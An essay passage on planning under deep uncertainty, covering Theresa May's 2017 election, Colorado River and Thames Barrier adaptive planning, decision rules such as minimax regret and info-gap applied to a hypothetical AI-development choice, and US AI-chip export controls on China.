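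May could have known that campaigns sometimes go badly wrong. The day after she announced the election, Kellner pointed to February 1974, when Edward Heath, another Conservative prime minister with a clear majority, called an early election to get the public's backing against striking coal miners. Heath led in the polls at first, but voters turned to jobs and prices, and he lost office. Kellner contrasted this with 1983, when Margaret Thatcher faced a left-wing Labour leader and Labour's support fell from 34 percent to 28 during the campaign. Despite the 1974 precedent, Kellner found it hard to see any result for May except a larger Conservative majority.

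Two precedents chosen for their resemblance to the case are weak evidence, and people remember failures better than successes. In *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, the political scientists Petra Schleiter and Margit Tavits (2016) examined 318 parliamentary elections in 27 European countries. They estimated that governments gained about five percentage points of the vote by calling an early election at a favourable moment, so the decision to call one is not generally foolish.

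May's result fits this research surprisingly well. The Conservative share rose by 5.5 points, the largest increase for any governing party since 1945, although this is not quite comparable with Schleiter and Tavits's figure, which estimated the gain over what a government would otherwise have won. She lost her majority because Labour's share rose by 9.5 points. A prime minister cannot infer from an average gain in votes how often the other side gains more, which was the outcome May most needed to consider.

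Two more recent snap elections had opposite results. In Japan, Sanae Takaichi called an election for February 2026, less than four months after becoming prime minister, and her party won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house. The vote came about three weeks after her announcement, so her opponents had less than half as long to recover as May's did. In France, President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and his alliance fell from about 250 seats to about 160. This result is evidence about calling an election from behind, although people often mention it alongside May's failure. Macron's party had just won about 15 percent of the vote in the European elections, less than half the share of the far-right National Rally.

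### How large a lead would have been enough

May already had a small majority, which her party had won in 2015 with a lead of 6.4 points. The election would leave her better off only if she won by a larger lead, though this threshold is rough because similar leads can produce different numbers of seats. In 2005 a Labour lead of 2.8 points gave a majority of 66, while in 2017 a Conservative lead of 2.4 points gave no majority.

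Bartle notes that Labour's rise in 2017 was the largest in any campaign since British election polling began in 1945. Britain had held nineteen general elections in that period before May called hers, so a cautious adviser might have given a collapse on that scale over seven weeks about one chance in twenty. If changes in the lead follow a bell curve and a fall of 17.6 points or more has that chance, the typical movement is just under 11 points, including polling error. This may be too pessimistic, since nothing so large had yet happened, so the table also shows smaller movements. The third column assumes that the adviser expected a final lead of 14 points, as the surveyed experts did.

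| Typical movement in the lead | Chance of finishing above 6.4 points, expecting 20 | Chance of finishing above 6.4 points, expecting 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 99 percent | 90 percent |
| 8 points | 96 percent | 83 percent |
| 10 points | 91 percent | 78 percent |

If May took the polls at face value, calling the election was a good bet, even allowing for large changes in the lead. If she expected part of the lead to fade, her chance of success was closer to 80 percent, and the decision depended on how much worse it would be to lose her majority than to forgo a larger one.

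If losing her majority was twice as bad for May as enlarging it was good, she needed a 67 percent chance of success. With a typical movement of 8 to 10 points, that requires an expected final lead of about 10 or 11 points, or 16 or 17 in the April polls if six points were likely to fade. She had 20, so on this assumption calling the election was a sound decision and she was unlucky. If the loss was six times the gain, as in the planner's example, she needed an 85.7 percent chance, which requires a poll lead of 21 to 23 points, slightly more than she had. A lead of 24 points would have survived even the fall that occurred.

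May's own case for the election suggests that the stakes were closer to the second version. She wanted a larger majority because small rebellions could wreck the negotiations, and losing her majority would leave her more exposed to those rebellions. So even with a 20-point lead, calling an election was a borderline decision because she could not undo it, although almost everyone who advised her or wrote about her at the time treated it as an easy one.

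## Water planning without a trusted forecast

Theresa May relied on a forecast that almost everyone around her trusted, but the managers of the Colorado River have no such forecast. The river supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest, and agreements from 1922 and 1944 give seven states and Mexico the right to 16.5 million acre-feet of it a year (an acre-foot would cover an acre of land one foot deep). The river no longer carries that much. *Looking Beyond Risk* (Prairie, 2021) puts its average flow at Lees Ferry, Arizona, at 12.3 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2021. Those years may have been a long drought or the start of a permanently drier climate, and historical records and climate models point to very different futures.

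The managers still have to decide what to build. Desalination plants and pipelines take many years to build, and the money spent on them can't be recovered if the rain returns. If the managers build nothing and the rain stays away, the reservoirs may fall too low to supply the cities.

Planners have traditionally made a best estimate of supply and demand and then looked for the cheapest plan that suits it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act" and argues that it goes wrong when nobody can predict well. Either people who dislike the plan dispute the projection and nothing gets done, or everyone accepts the projection and adopts a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. The paper recommends Robust Decision Making, a RAND method in which analysts start with a plan rather than a forecast, search for futures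 in which the plan would fail, and then change it.

### One river, 23,508 futures

In January 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the Colorado River with the states, began a study of the river's next fifty years. RAND researchers joined later, and Groves, Fischbach and colleagues described their methods in *Adapting to a changing Colorado River* (2013).

The method begins with the parties agreeing on their goals, the actions they could take, the factors they cannot control, and the model that connects these things. They do not have to agree on what will happen. On the Colorado River, one goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, from falling below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month.

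Analysts then test the plan against many possible futures. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) took river flows from four sources and combined each flow sequence with six paths for water demand and two sets of rules for operating the big reservoirs after 2026.

| Source of the river flows | Flow sequences | Futures (sequences × 6 × 2) |
|---|---|---|
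| Measurements from about the last 100 years | 103 | 1,236 |
| Reconstruction of nearly 1,250 years | 1,244 | 14,928 |
| Blend of the measurements and the reconstruction | 500 | 6,000 |
| Climate models | 112 | 1,344 |
| Total | 1,959 | 23,508 |

The Bureau's model simulated the river month by month to 2060 in each future. Without new measures, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet before 2027 in 13 percent of the simulations, and between 2041 and 2060 in 40 percent.

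Managers also need to know what to watch for, so the analysts next looked for the conditions in which the current plan fails. They used an algorithm to search the results for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. For Lake Mead, that description was a river flow averaging less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the whole period and less than 13 million in its driest eight years.

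Another failure, which occurred in 19 percent of the simulations, was that the four upstream states did not deliver the water they owe the three downstream states. It tended to occur when the long-run average flow was below 13.8 million acre-feet and the average over the driest eight years was below 11.2 million. Both conditions held in 85 percent of the failures, and 87 percent of the simulations that met both were failures. In 1,000 simulations with 190 failures, these conditions would therefore identify about 162 failures, miss 28 and raise 24 false alarms. Neither the path of demand nor the operating rules made much difference to this failure, so people can plan for it without agreeing on how fast Arizona will grow.

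The river has already had a worse drought than the one in the Lake Mead description. Its flow averaged 12.3 million acre-feet a year over the 22 years to 2021, which is drier than the description's 13 million and nearly three times as long as its eight years. A plan based on the past century's average would have treated a drought that was already happening as an unlikely extreme.

Prairie used the same approach for a much nearer date. He took 332 flow sequences without choosing one as the most likely. In 30 of them, Lake Powell, the big reservoir upstream of Lake Mead, fell too low by the end of 2026 for its dam to generate power. This was likely if the flow from 2021 to 2026 averaged 11.4 million acre-feet or less. It had averaged 11.5 million over the previous five years. Even a manager who trusted none of the sequences could see that a repeat of those five years would leave almost no margin.

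### What to build now and what to leave

The study's organizers asked the public for ideas and received about 160. They combined similar ones and put 36 options into their largest package, which would add or save 6.3 million acre-feet a year for about $7.9 billion a year. When the analysts simulated the part of this package that helps the river system itself, which would cost about $5 billion a year, the share of years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet fell from 22 percent to 2 percent.

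Building everything at once wastes a lot of money if the climate turns out to be favourable. The analysts therefore also simulated a manager who checks the reservoirs and recent flows every year and starts the next project on a list only when they fall below trigger levels. They tried four lists. The first favoured reliable sources of water, the second avoided environmental harm, the third included every project on either of those lists, and the fourth included only the projects on both. By 2060 these plans cost from about $2 billion to $5 billion a year, and up to $7 billion with the flows from the climate models. None of them prevented every failure, and neither did building everything as early as possible.

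The choice of trigger matters as much as the choice of projects. Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, later tested the same list of projects in the same future with two triggers. The more sensitive trigger started projects earlier and kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet, but the lake fell below that level with the other trigger. Across all the futures, sensitive triggers led to fewer failures and a wider range of possible costs. Managers can use the analysis to see this trade-off, but they have to decide how much safety to pay for.

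To find out what should start immediately, the analysts counted how often the simulated managers needed each option within five years of its becoming available. Urban and industrial water conservation was needed often enough to start immediately under all four lists. Farm conservation met that standard under one list, and under all four if the river was running low. Desalinating seawater from the Pacific or the Gulf of California could wait for signs of a serious decline. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) named urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination as the consistently effective options, although the groundwater plants could also wait in most simulations.

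The states could begin saving water without first agreeing about the climate, because saving water was useful in nearly every future. Their disagreement affected only the expensive projects, which they could put off.

### Postponing the choice of a barrier

London has a similar problem with the sea. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that opened in 1984, closes when a storm in the North Sea pushes water up the river. London will eventually have to upgrade or replace it, at a cost of £1.6 billion to £5.3 billion. Planners began work on this in 2002. Their central estimate, based on 2006 government guidance, was that extreme water levels would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100. Their worst case was 4.2 metres, which they later cut to 2.7. London can't move a barrier or recover the money once it is built. One sized for the central estimate might be useless long before it wore out, and one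 sized for 4.2 metres might waste billions.

The planners' answer, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, came out in 2012. It uses adaptation pathways, which are sequences of measures with marked points where planners can switch to another sequence. The planners worked out how much sea-level rise each measure could cope with, and so when the next would be needed. One pathway raises the smaller defences after a rise of 20 to 30 centimetres, adjusts the existing barrier to close against higher water after 60 to 70, and rebuilds parts of it after 80 to 90. Together these measures can cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. A rise of four metres would require a barrage, a much larger structure across the river.

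All the pathways start with the same work on existing walls and gates, and they differ only after the sea has risen by more than 50 centimetres. The planners could therefore approve the early work and leave the decision about the barrier to their successors, who would know more. They lost very little by waiting, because the present barrier should last until about 2070.

Postponing is safe only if the warning comes early enough to build. Suppose a new defence must be ready when the sea has risen by H, the sea rises by r each year, and planning and construction take L years. The trigger then has to be at

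H − rL.

If H is 60 centimetres and the work takes 30 years, the trigger is 45 centimetres when the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year and 30 centimetres when it rises by 10 millimetres a year. Planners who keep the 45-centimetre trigger at the faster rate will finish the defence 15 years late.

The time needed to deliver a new barrier matters just as much, and the planners underestimated it. The 2012 plan called for a choice of barrier by 2050 and a working defence by 2070. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought the choice forward to 2040, extending the allowance from 20 years to 30, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reported that the sea had risen about as the plan expected, so faster sea-level rise was not the reason for the change.

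The update also brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier, from 2065 to 2050. The barrier has to close more often as high tides get higher, and engineers want no more than about 50 closures a year on average so that they have enough time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Barrier closures are one of the ten indicators tracked under the plan, and the deadline would have stayed at 2065 if the plan had covered only changes in the sea.

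Waiting has already helped London avoid committing to an option based on a ranking that lasted about ten years. In 2012 the planners favoured two options, upgrading the present barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had moved much closer together, and the agency decided to keep every option open and reassess them by 2030.

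People still have to act when a trigger is reached. The Environment Agency is responsible for only 12 percent of the more than 3,000 defences, the chair of the review's advisory group said in the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). Landowners and local authorities have to raise most of the others. But the agency has kept reviewing the plan. In *Taking an adaptive approach*, it promises a review every five years and a new plan every ten, and it published a ten-year review in 2021 and a summary of the fifteen-year one in August 2026.

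### Rules for choosing without probabilities

Once analysts know how each plan does in each future, somebody has to pick one. Suppose the planner from the first section now has to decide how fast her country should develop AI. She can build fast, build in stages with safety tests before each stage, or halt. Progress may turn out to be slow. It may be fast, with safeguards that work, or fast with safeguards that fail. The payoffs are invented, in units of whatever she values:

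| Strategy | Slow progress | Fast, safeguards work | Fast, safeguards fail | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 8 | 10 | −40 | 40 |
| Staged | 6 | 7 | −8 | 8 |
| Halt | 0 | −5 | 0 | 15 |

A strategy's regret in a future is how much less it scores than the best strategy for that future. If progress is fast and the safeguards work, building fast is best and scores 10. Halting scores −5, so its regret is 15. Staged development scores 7, so its regret is 3. The last column gives each strategy's largest regret across the three futures.

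The minimax regret rule is to choose the strategy whose maximum regret is smallest, which here is staged development. This compromise is never far from the best choice, though it is not the best in any of the three futures. A planner who looked only at the worst payoff would halt instead, because halting never loses more than 5 units, but she would forgo 8 or 15 units in the other futures.

Bloom found that keeping the current plan for the Colorado led to high regret in dry futures, while building everything led to high regret in wet ones. Plans with triggers did reasonably well in both.

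Satisficing means setting a standard for a good enough outcome and preferring the strategy that meets it in the most futures. The 1,000-foot line at Lake Mead is one such standard. If the planner's standard is never to lose more than 10, staged development and halting both meet it in all three futures, while building fast meets it in two. If her standard is to avoid any loss, each strategy meets it in two of the three futures, so the rule favors none of them. She has to be able to defend her standard, because a small change in it can change which strategy the rule favors.

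Info-gap analysis, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a strategy falls short of what the planner requires. Let q be the chance that progress is fast and the safeguards fail, q̂ her best estimate of it, V(s, q) the expected value of strategy s, and r the least she will accept. The robustness of a strategy is

max{h : V(s, q) ≥ r for every q within h of q̂}.

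Suppose she estimates a 5 percent chance of failure and a 50 percent chance of slow progress, and requires an expected value of at least 4. Building fast meets that requirement if the chance of failure is at most 10 percent, so it can tolerate an error of 5 percentage points in her estimate. Staged development meets it up to 16.7 percent, so it can tolerate an error of 11.7 points. If she required 6 instead, staged development would fall short even at her best estimate, while building fast would meet the requirement with a margin of one point. People who require a high return need things to go well, so the riskier strategy is more robust for them.

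Info-gap has a weakness when forecasts may be overconfident, because it starts from the best estimate and searches outward. If a planner estimates a 5 percent chance of failure and the true chance is 30 percent, knowing that her strategy would survive a small error around 5 percent does not help her much.

### What probabilities would add

Someone who trusts expected values would ask why the planner does not simply estimate the chance of failure. With slow progress fixed at 50 percent, the expected values are

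build fast: 0.5 × 8 + (0.5 − q) × 10 − 40q = 9 − 50q

staged: 0.5 × 6 + (0.5 − q) × 7 − 8q = 6.5 − 15q.

At a 5 percent chance of failure, building fast is worth 6.5 and staged development 5.75. At 10 percent, they are worth 4 and 5. The two are equal at 2.5/35, or 7.1 percent, above which staged development is worth more.

Minimax regret does not use probabilities, so it selects staged development whether the chance of failure is 10 percent or one in a million. At one in a million, the planner would give up about 2.5 units for protection against something that will almost certainly not happen. Used alone, the rule is hard to defend when people have good evidence about the probabilities.

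The break-even figure is useful to people who cannot agree on a probability. Halting has an expected value of 5q − 2.5, so it is better than staged development only when the chance of failure is above 45 percent. An adviser who puts that chance at 10 percent and another who puts it at 40 would therefore both recommend staged development. The planner can also check which of her assumptions matter. The switch from building fast to staged development comes at an 8.6 percent chance of failure if the chance of slow progress is zero, and at 6 percent if it is 90 percent. So in this example the decision depends on whether the safeguards work and hardly at all on how soon AI will advance.

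Analysts using Robust Decision Making, roughly as Lempert and colleagues describe it, ask what people would have to believe to prefer one option to another. The parties can then discuss whether that belief is reasonable, which is usually easier than agreeing on a number.

### Probabilities hidden in the list of futures

Critics reply that the method still relies on judgments of probability, because someone has to choose which futures to include. The planner's table has no future in which a rival refuses to wait. Suppose she adds one, in which building fast yields 5 and the other two strategies lose 40 because the rival takes control. The maximum regret of staged development and of halting rises to 45, while that of building fast stays at 40, so building fast becomes the minimax regret choice. If she leaves this future out because she finds it far-fetched, she is making an unstated judgment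 about its probability.

In the Colorado study, the 1,250-year reconstruction supplied nearly 64 percent of the 23,508 futures and the climate models less than 6 percent, only because the reconstruction was longer. The analysts repeated some futures so that each source counted for a quarter of the total, but equal weighting is still a choice of weights. The Bureau warned readers not to treat the share of simulations that failed as the chance of failure. It also tested other weights, which made only a modest difference to the conditions it had found. Testing other weights is the right check, but it doesn't cover futures that nobody thought to include.

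Ordinary forecasts have the same problem, but worse, because they usually include only one future. In 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others over thousands of runs, and Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation. The agencies had considered a single future, and their result depended on an assumption in it that many people found unrealistic.

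Planners also need probabilities at the end, when they decide whether conditions have changed enough to act. Bloom imagined a manager who in 2012 gave a 50 percent chance to declining flows, 25 percent to a severe decline and 25 percent to everything else, and who revised these figures as each decade's flows came in. By his calculation, once a severe decline is about 30 percent likely, the study's options are probably insufficient and the region needs bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water. Planners can find this threshold with the exploratory method, but they still need a forecaster to estimate whether the probability of a severe decline has reached it.

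### An option nobody wants

A more technical complaint is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which option minimax regret recommends. Suppose an official proposes spending the whole budget on defences against runaway AI, which pays 10 if the safeguards fail and loses 10 in both other futures. The planner rejects the proposal because its maximum regret is 20. But if the safeguards fail, the best available payoff is now 10 instead of 0, which adds 10 to every other option's regret in that future. Staged development now has a maximum regret of 18, while halting still has 15, so the planner switches from staged development to halting.

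Neither expected values nor a fixed standard such as the 1,000-foot line has this problem. An adviser who wanted the planner to halt could exploit the rule by adding options to the list. The sensible defence is to show the planner the payoffs and the regrets together and check whether adding or removing a few options changes her choice. The Colorado analysts avoided the problem by not naming a best portfolio. They wrote that they were comparing portfolios to show what each choice involved, and they left the decision to the states.

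### What robustness costs

Robust strategies usually do slightly worse in the future that people think most likely. Staged development leaves the planner 2 units worse off if she is right that progress will be slow, and 0.75 units worse off on average if the chance of failure really is 5 percent. A country that accepts this kind of loss on every decision will fall behind one that does not, unless some of the disasters it guards against would otherwise have happened.

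Plans that change as information arrives can make the premium much smaller. In 2007 RAND re-examined the 25-year plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's planners had not considered climate change, and the plan ran at least 20 percent over its expected cost in 120 of 200 futures. Costs were high when three things happened together: rainfall fell by a tenth or more, less of it soaked into the ground, and imported supplies declined more than expected. The agency could reduce the 120 bad futures to about 30 by keeping the same early projects, checking supply against demand every five years, and responding if the gap became too large. If it also expanded its water recycling and its storage of surplus water for dry years, it could reduce them to 25.

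A careful Bayesian (someone who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities and updates them on evidence) would often make the same decisions as someone using methods like minimax regret, so some people object that these methods are unnecessary. Suppose the planner's advisers put the chance of failure at 2 percent, but she thinks there is a one in four chance that their reasoning is wrong, in which case the chance of failure would be 30 percent. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 30, or 9 percent. That is above the 7.1 percent threshold, so she builds in stages, as minimax regret recommends.

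For a single choice, however, only the average of her estimates matters. Someone who thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 0 or 10 percent should act like someone who is sure it is 5, and both should build fast. A wider spread of estimates leads to caution here only if it raises the average, which it tends to do for very small probabilities because they have far more room to rise than to fall. The spread matters in itself if the planner can learn more before she commits. Learning whether the figure is 0 or 10 would be worth half a unit to her, and nothing to the person who is already sure.

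I would put the practical case for these methods lower than their supporters sometimes do, but it is a good case.

A Bayesian needs honest probabilities, spread over a wide range of outcomes, to reach the cautious answer. The officials in Friedman's surveys would not have supplied them, since they were wrong in more than a quarter of the cases where they claimed certainty. Testing a plan against bad futures makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise have treated as impossible. It also lets a group act when its members disagree about the probabilities, as the Colorado River states did when they could all support saving water.

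### Whether the plans turn out better

The evidence that these methods improve real outcomes is thin, and most of it comes from models. The fall from 120 bad futures to 25 in California, and from 22 percent of years to 2 percent at Lake Mead, occurred in the same simulations the analysts had used to find the plans' weaknesses. A plan will look better on the futures used to shape it. The results would be more convincing if the analysts had tested the plans on futures they had set aside, or if the improvement had appeared in water bills.

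The evidence that people use the methods is better. Lempert and colleagues report that many other water agencies took up Robust Decision Making after the California project. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the Bureau of Reclamation began exploring this family of methods with the 2012 study. Planners in other countries have copied the Thames approach. But organizations adopt many methods that do not work, and a method that lets people avoid arguing about climate change would be popular even if it did not lead to better reservoirs.

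The insurance debate is a slightly stronger case, because the analysis contradicted two government agencies and Congress then renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis made a significant contribution. But Congress may have had other reasons, and we can't tell from its decision whether taxpayers were better off.

The Thames has provided the most direct test so far of a plan with triggers. The planners said in advance what they would monitor, monitored it, and moved two deadlines as a result. That is how such a plan is supposed to work, and many never get that far. Whether London will be safer or richer for it depends on decisions due in 2040 and on later storms, and even then we won't be able to compare the outcome with what would have happened if London had chosen its barrier in 2012.

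Tetlock could score thousands of forecasts within a few years because each had a definite answer. A fifty-year water plan gives one result, decades later, and that result depends heavily on the weather. Researchers could learn something sooner by giving separate teams the same past decision, hiding what happened next, and randomly assigning each team to use either Robust Decision Making or an ordinary forecast. The method's developers say its effects still need more extensive evaluation.

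Anyone applying even good results from water planning to AI would need to be careful. The Thames planners can expect decades of warning, because the sea rises by only millimetres a year and people have measured it for generations. In the planner's table, staged development loses 8 instead of 40 when the safeguards fail, but only if the tests between stages catch the failure in time. If the tests would miss it, staged development loses about as much as building fast, and its maximum regret rises from 8 to nearly 40.

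## American decisions on selling AI chips to China

The Thames planners could leave their hardest choice to successors who would know more. American officials deciding which AI chips China may buy have more to lose by waiting, because every year without American chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have. Since October 2022 Washington has tightened its rules, loosened them and tightened them again, each time relying on a forecast of what the chips would do for China.

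AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best ones. Once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, the US government cannot recall them, and they keep working for years.

### Four years of decisions

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. From then on, companies needed a licence to ship the best AI chips to China, and officials would normally refuse it. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible".

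The export controls rested on a forecast that computing power would decide who led in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites the historian Chris Miller, who traced the controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive AI progress. The forecast was a good one to make before ChatGPT existed. But the controls covered only shipments, so a Chinese company could still legally rent the same chips in Malaysia.

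In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration greatly expanded its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system for chip exports and added controls on the weights of some advanced models. Brookings attributes this rule to the belief that superintelligence was a few years away and that delaying China even briefly would therefore give America a permanent advantage. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

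The American government also reversed its policy on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20. In July they promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". This relied on a forecast that Chinese companies would buy the chip, but Beijing told them to avoid it.

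In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government. Sullivan told the New York Times, "We are literally handing away our advantage." The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not have to wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples. Shipments of each product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received.

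Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that "very few" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling them under licence, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which is largely based on Bloomberg's reporting.

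Renting was the bigger source of supply. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies got as much as a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to certain data centres. The rule covers any data centre, in any country, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers this low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

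The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

Congress may go further. Faisal reports that the leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The others would require tracking of exported chips and restrict sales of chipmaking machines. None of the three had become law by 5 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the head of an AI security advocacy group put the chance of at least a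 couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent.

### The case for selling

Chinese developers have written years of software for Nvidia's chips, and adapting it to another company's chips is slow and expensive. As long as they can buy American chips, most will put off the move. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, then has fewer customers, less money for research and fewer engineers finding faults in its products. Nvidia gets the revenue instead and spends some of it on its next generation of chips. America can also threaten to cut off supply for as long as Chinese buyers depend on its chips.

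Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He has a financial interest in saying so, since Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, even while telling investors to expect nothing from the country.

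The argument for selling chips is weakest on how Beijing will respond. China's government wants Huawei to succeed and can protect Huawei's domestic market even if the United States allows sales, as it did with the H20. When it approved some H200 imports, it attached conditions meant to keep China moving towards self-reliance. Theresa May's advisers made a similar mistake when they treated her poll lead as if the opposition would not respond to it.

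### The case for refusing

Opponents of sales think Chinese AI companies' main shortage is chips. The companies have excellent engineers and plenty of electricity, but cannot get enough advanced chips at home. Each chip they import can be used to train models, run AI agents or serve the armed forces, and Washington cannot prevent this by changing its policy later.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says America should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in blocking these sales, because Chinese companies sell cheaper rivals to its models and would compete with it for already scarce chips if the sales were allowed.

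Some of the evidence comes from people with different interests. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Some Chinese companies rented chips abroad, and others smuggled them, which people don't usually do when they can buy what they need as easily at home. Huang conceded the smuggling to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules.

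Smuggling also weakens the case for refusal, because a ban that leaks costs American companies sales without keeping all the chips out of China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that it suspected of violating the controls, in 2024. The rule on rented chips came two years later, a few days after Huang had resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. (Nvidia's board reinstated him within a fortnight.)

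### How the forecasts decide the answer

An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose Huawei makes the equivalent of 500,000 H200s this year, and America can sell China a million a year. Huawei's output would grow by 40 percent a year if America sells, and by 60 percent if America refuses and leaves Huawei the market to itself.

| Year | New chips in China if America sells | New chips in China if America refuses |
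|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 million | 0.50 million |
| 3 | 1.98 million | 1.28 million |
| 4 | 2.37 million | 2.05 million |
| 5 | 2.92 million | 3.28 million |
| 7 | 4.76 million | 8.39 million |

If the US refuses to sell AI chips to China, China will have fewer new chips for the first four years than if the US sells, but more from the fifth year on. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI to come within four years should therefore refuse, while someone who expects it in the late 2030s should sell. They could agree on every figure in the table and still recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

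They may also disagree about Huawei. If a protected market raises its growth only from 40 to 45 percent, the change comes in the eighth year instead of the fifth. If Beijing protects Huawei anyway, American refusal to sell chips hardly affects its growth. Forecasts of Huawei's output also vary widely. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later Bloomberg reported that it planned to make about 600,000 of its best model alone in 2026. A million imported H200s would transform China's supply if the first figure is right, but would add much less if the second is, particularly if Huawei kept growing at that rate.

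The size of the American lead matters too. If selling the chips sped up Chinese companies by three months, that would eliminate a third of a nine-month lead, or all of a three-month lead.

### An argument that depended on a plateau

In January 2026 Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in Foreign Affairs that much of chip policy depends on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a long plateau. If superintelligence is achievable, they argued, America should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. A Brookings commentary in February accepted this framing but took the plateau view, arguing that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. If so, keeping the best chips from China would shut American companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market for little gain.

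That premise no longer holds, because AI progress sped up in 2026 instead of plateauing. By November, the AI Futures Project expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027 unless companies slowed down. Such researchers would need chips to run, so computing power may matter more now than it did when Brookings wrote.

The commentary's if-then argument may still be right, but it now favours tighter controls. Its other evidence, which does not depend on a plateau, is that the Chinese company Zhipu had built GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to those of American models, entirely on Chinese chips. This counts against the view that controls can stop Chinese AI. It is weaker evidence that chips don't matter, because a company with enough chips to train one good model may still have too few to run thousands of experiments or serve millions of customers.

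Commentators were also too willing to act on one forecast. If selling had the same payoffs as the planner's step, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a plateau was above 85.7 percent. Even with a loss of 20 instead of 60, the chance would have to be above 67 percent. Disappointing results on a few tests could not justify that much confidence when people had so often underestimated AI in previous years. An H200 sold in February would have kept working for years after the reason for selling it had disappeared. Very few were sold, but more because of Beijing and slow paperwork than because anyone was cautious about the forecast.

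Supporters of controls could make the same mistake in reverse. If they refuse to sell because they are certain superintelligence will arrive in 2027, and progress instead slows in 2028, they will have protected Huawei from American competition for several years with little benefit.

### How many months ahead

Published estimates of the American lead over China ran from about three months to about nine during 2026. The usual method is to take the best Chinese model and find out when an American model first did as well. If A(t) is the best American score at time t and C(t) the best Chinese score, the lead L is the number of months for which

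A(t − L) = C(t).

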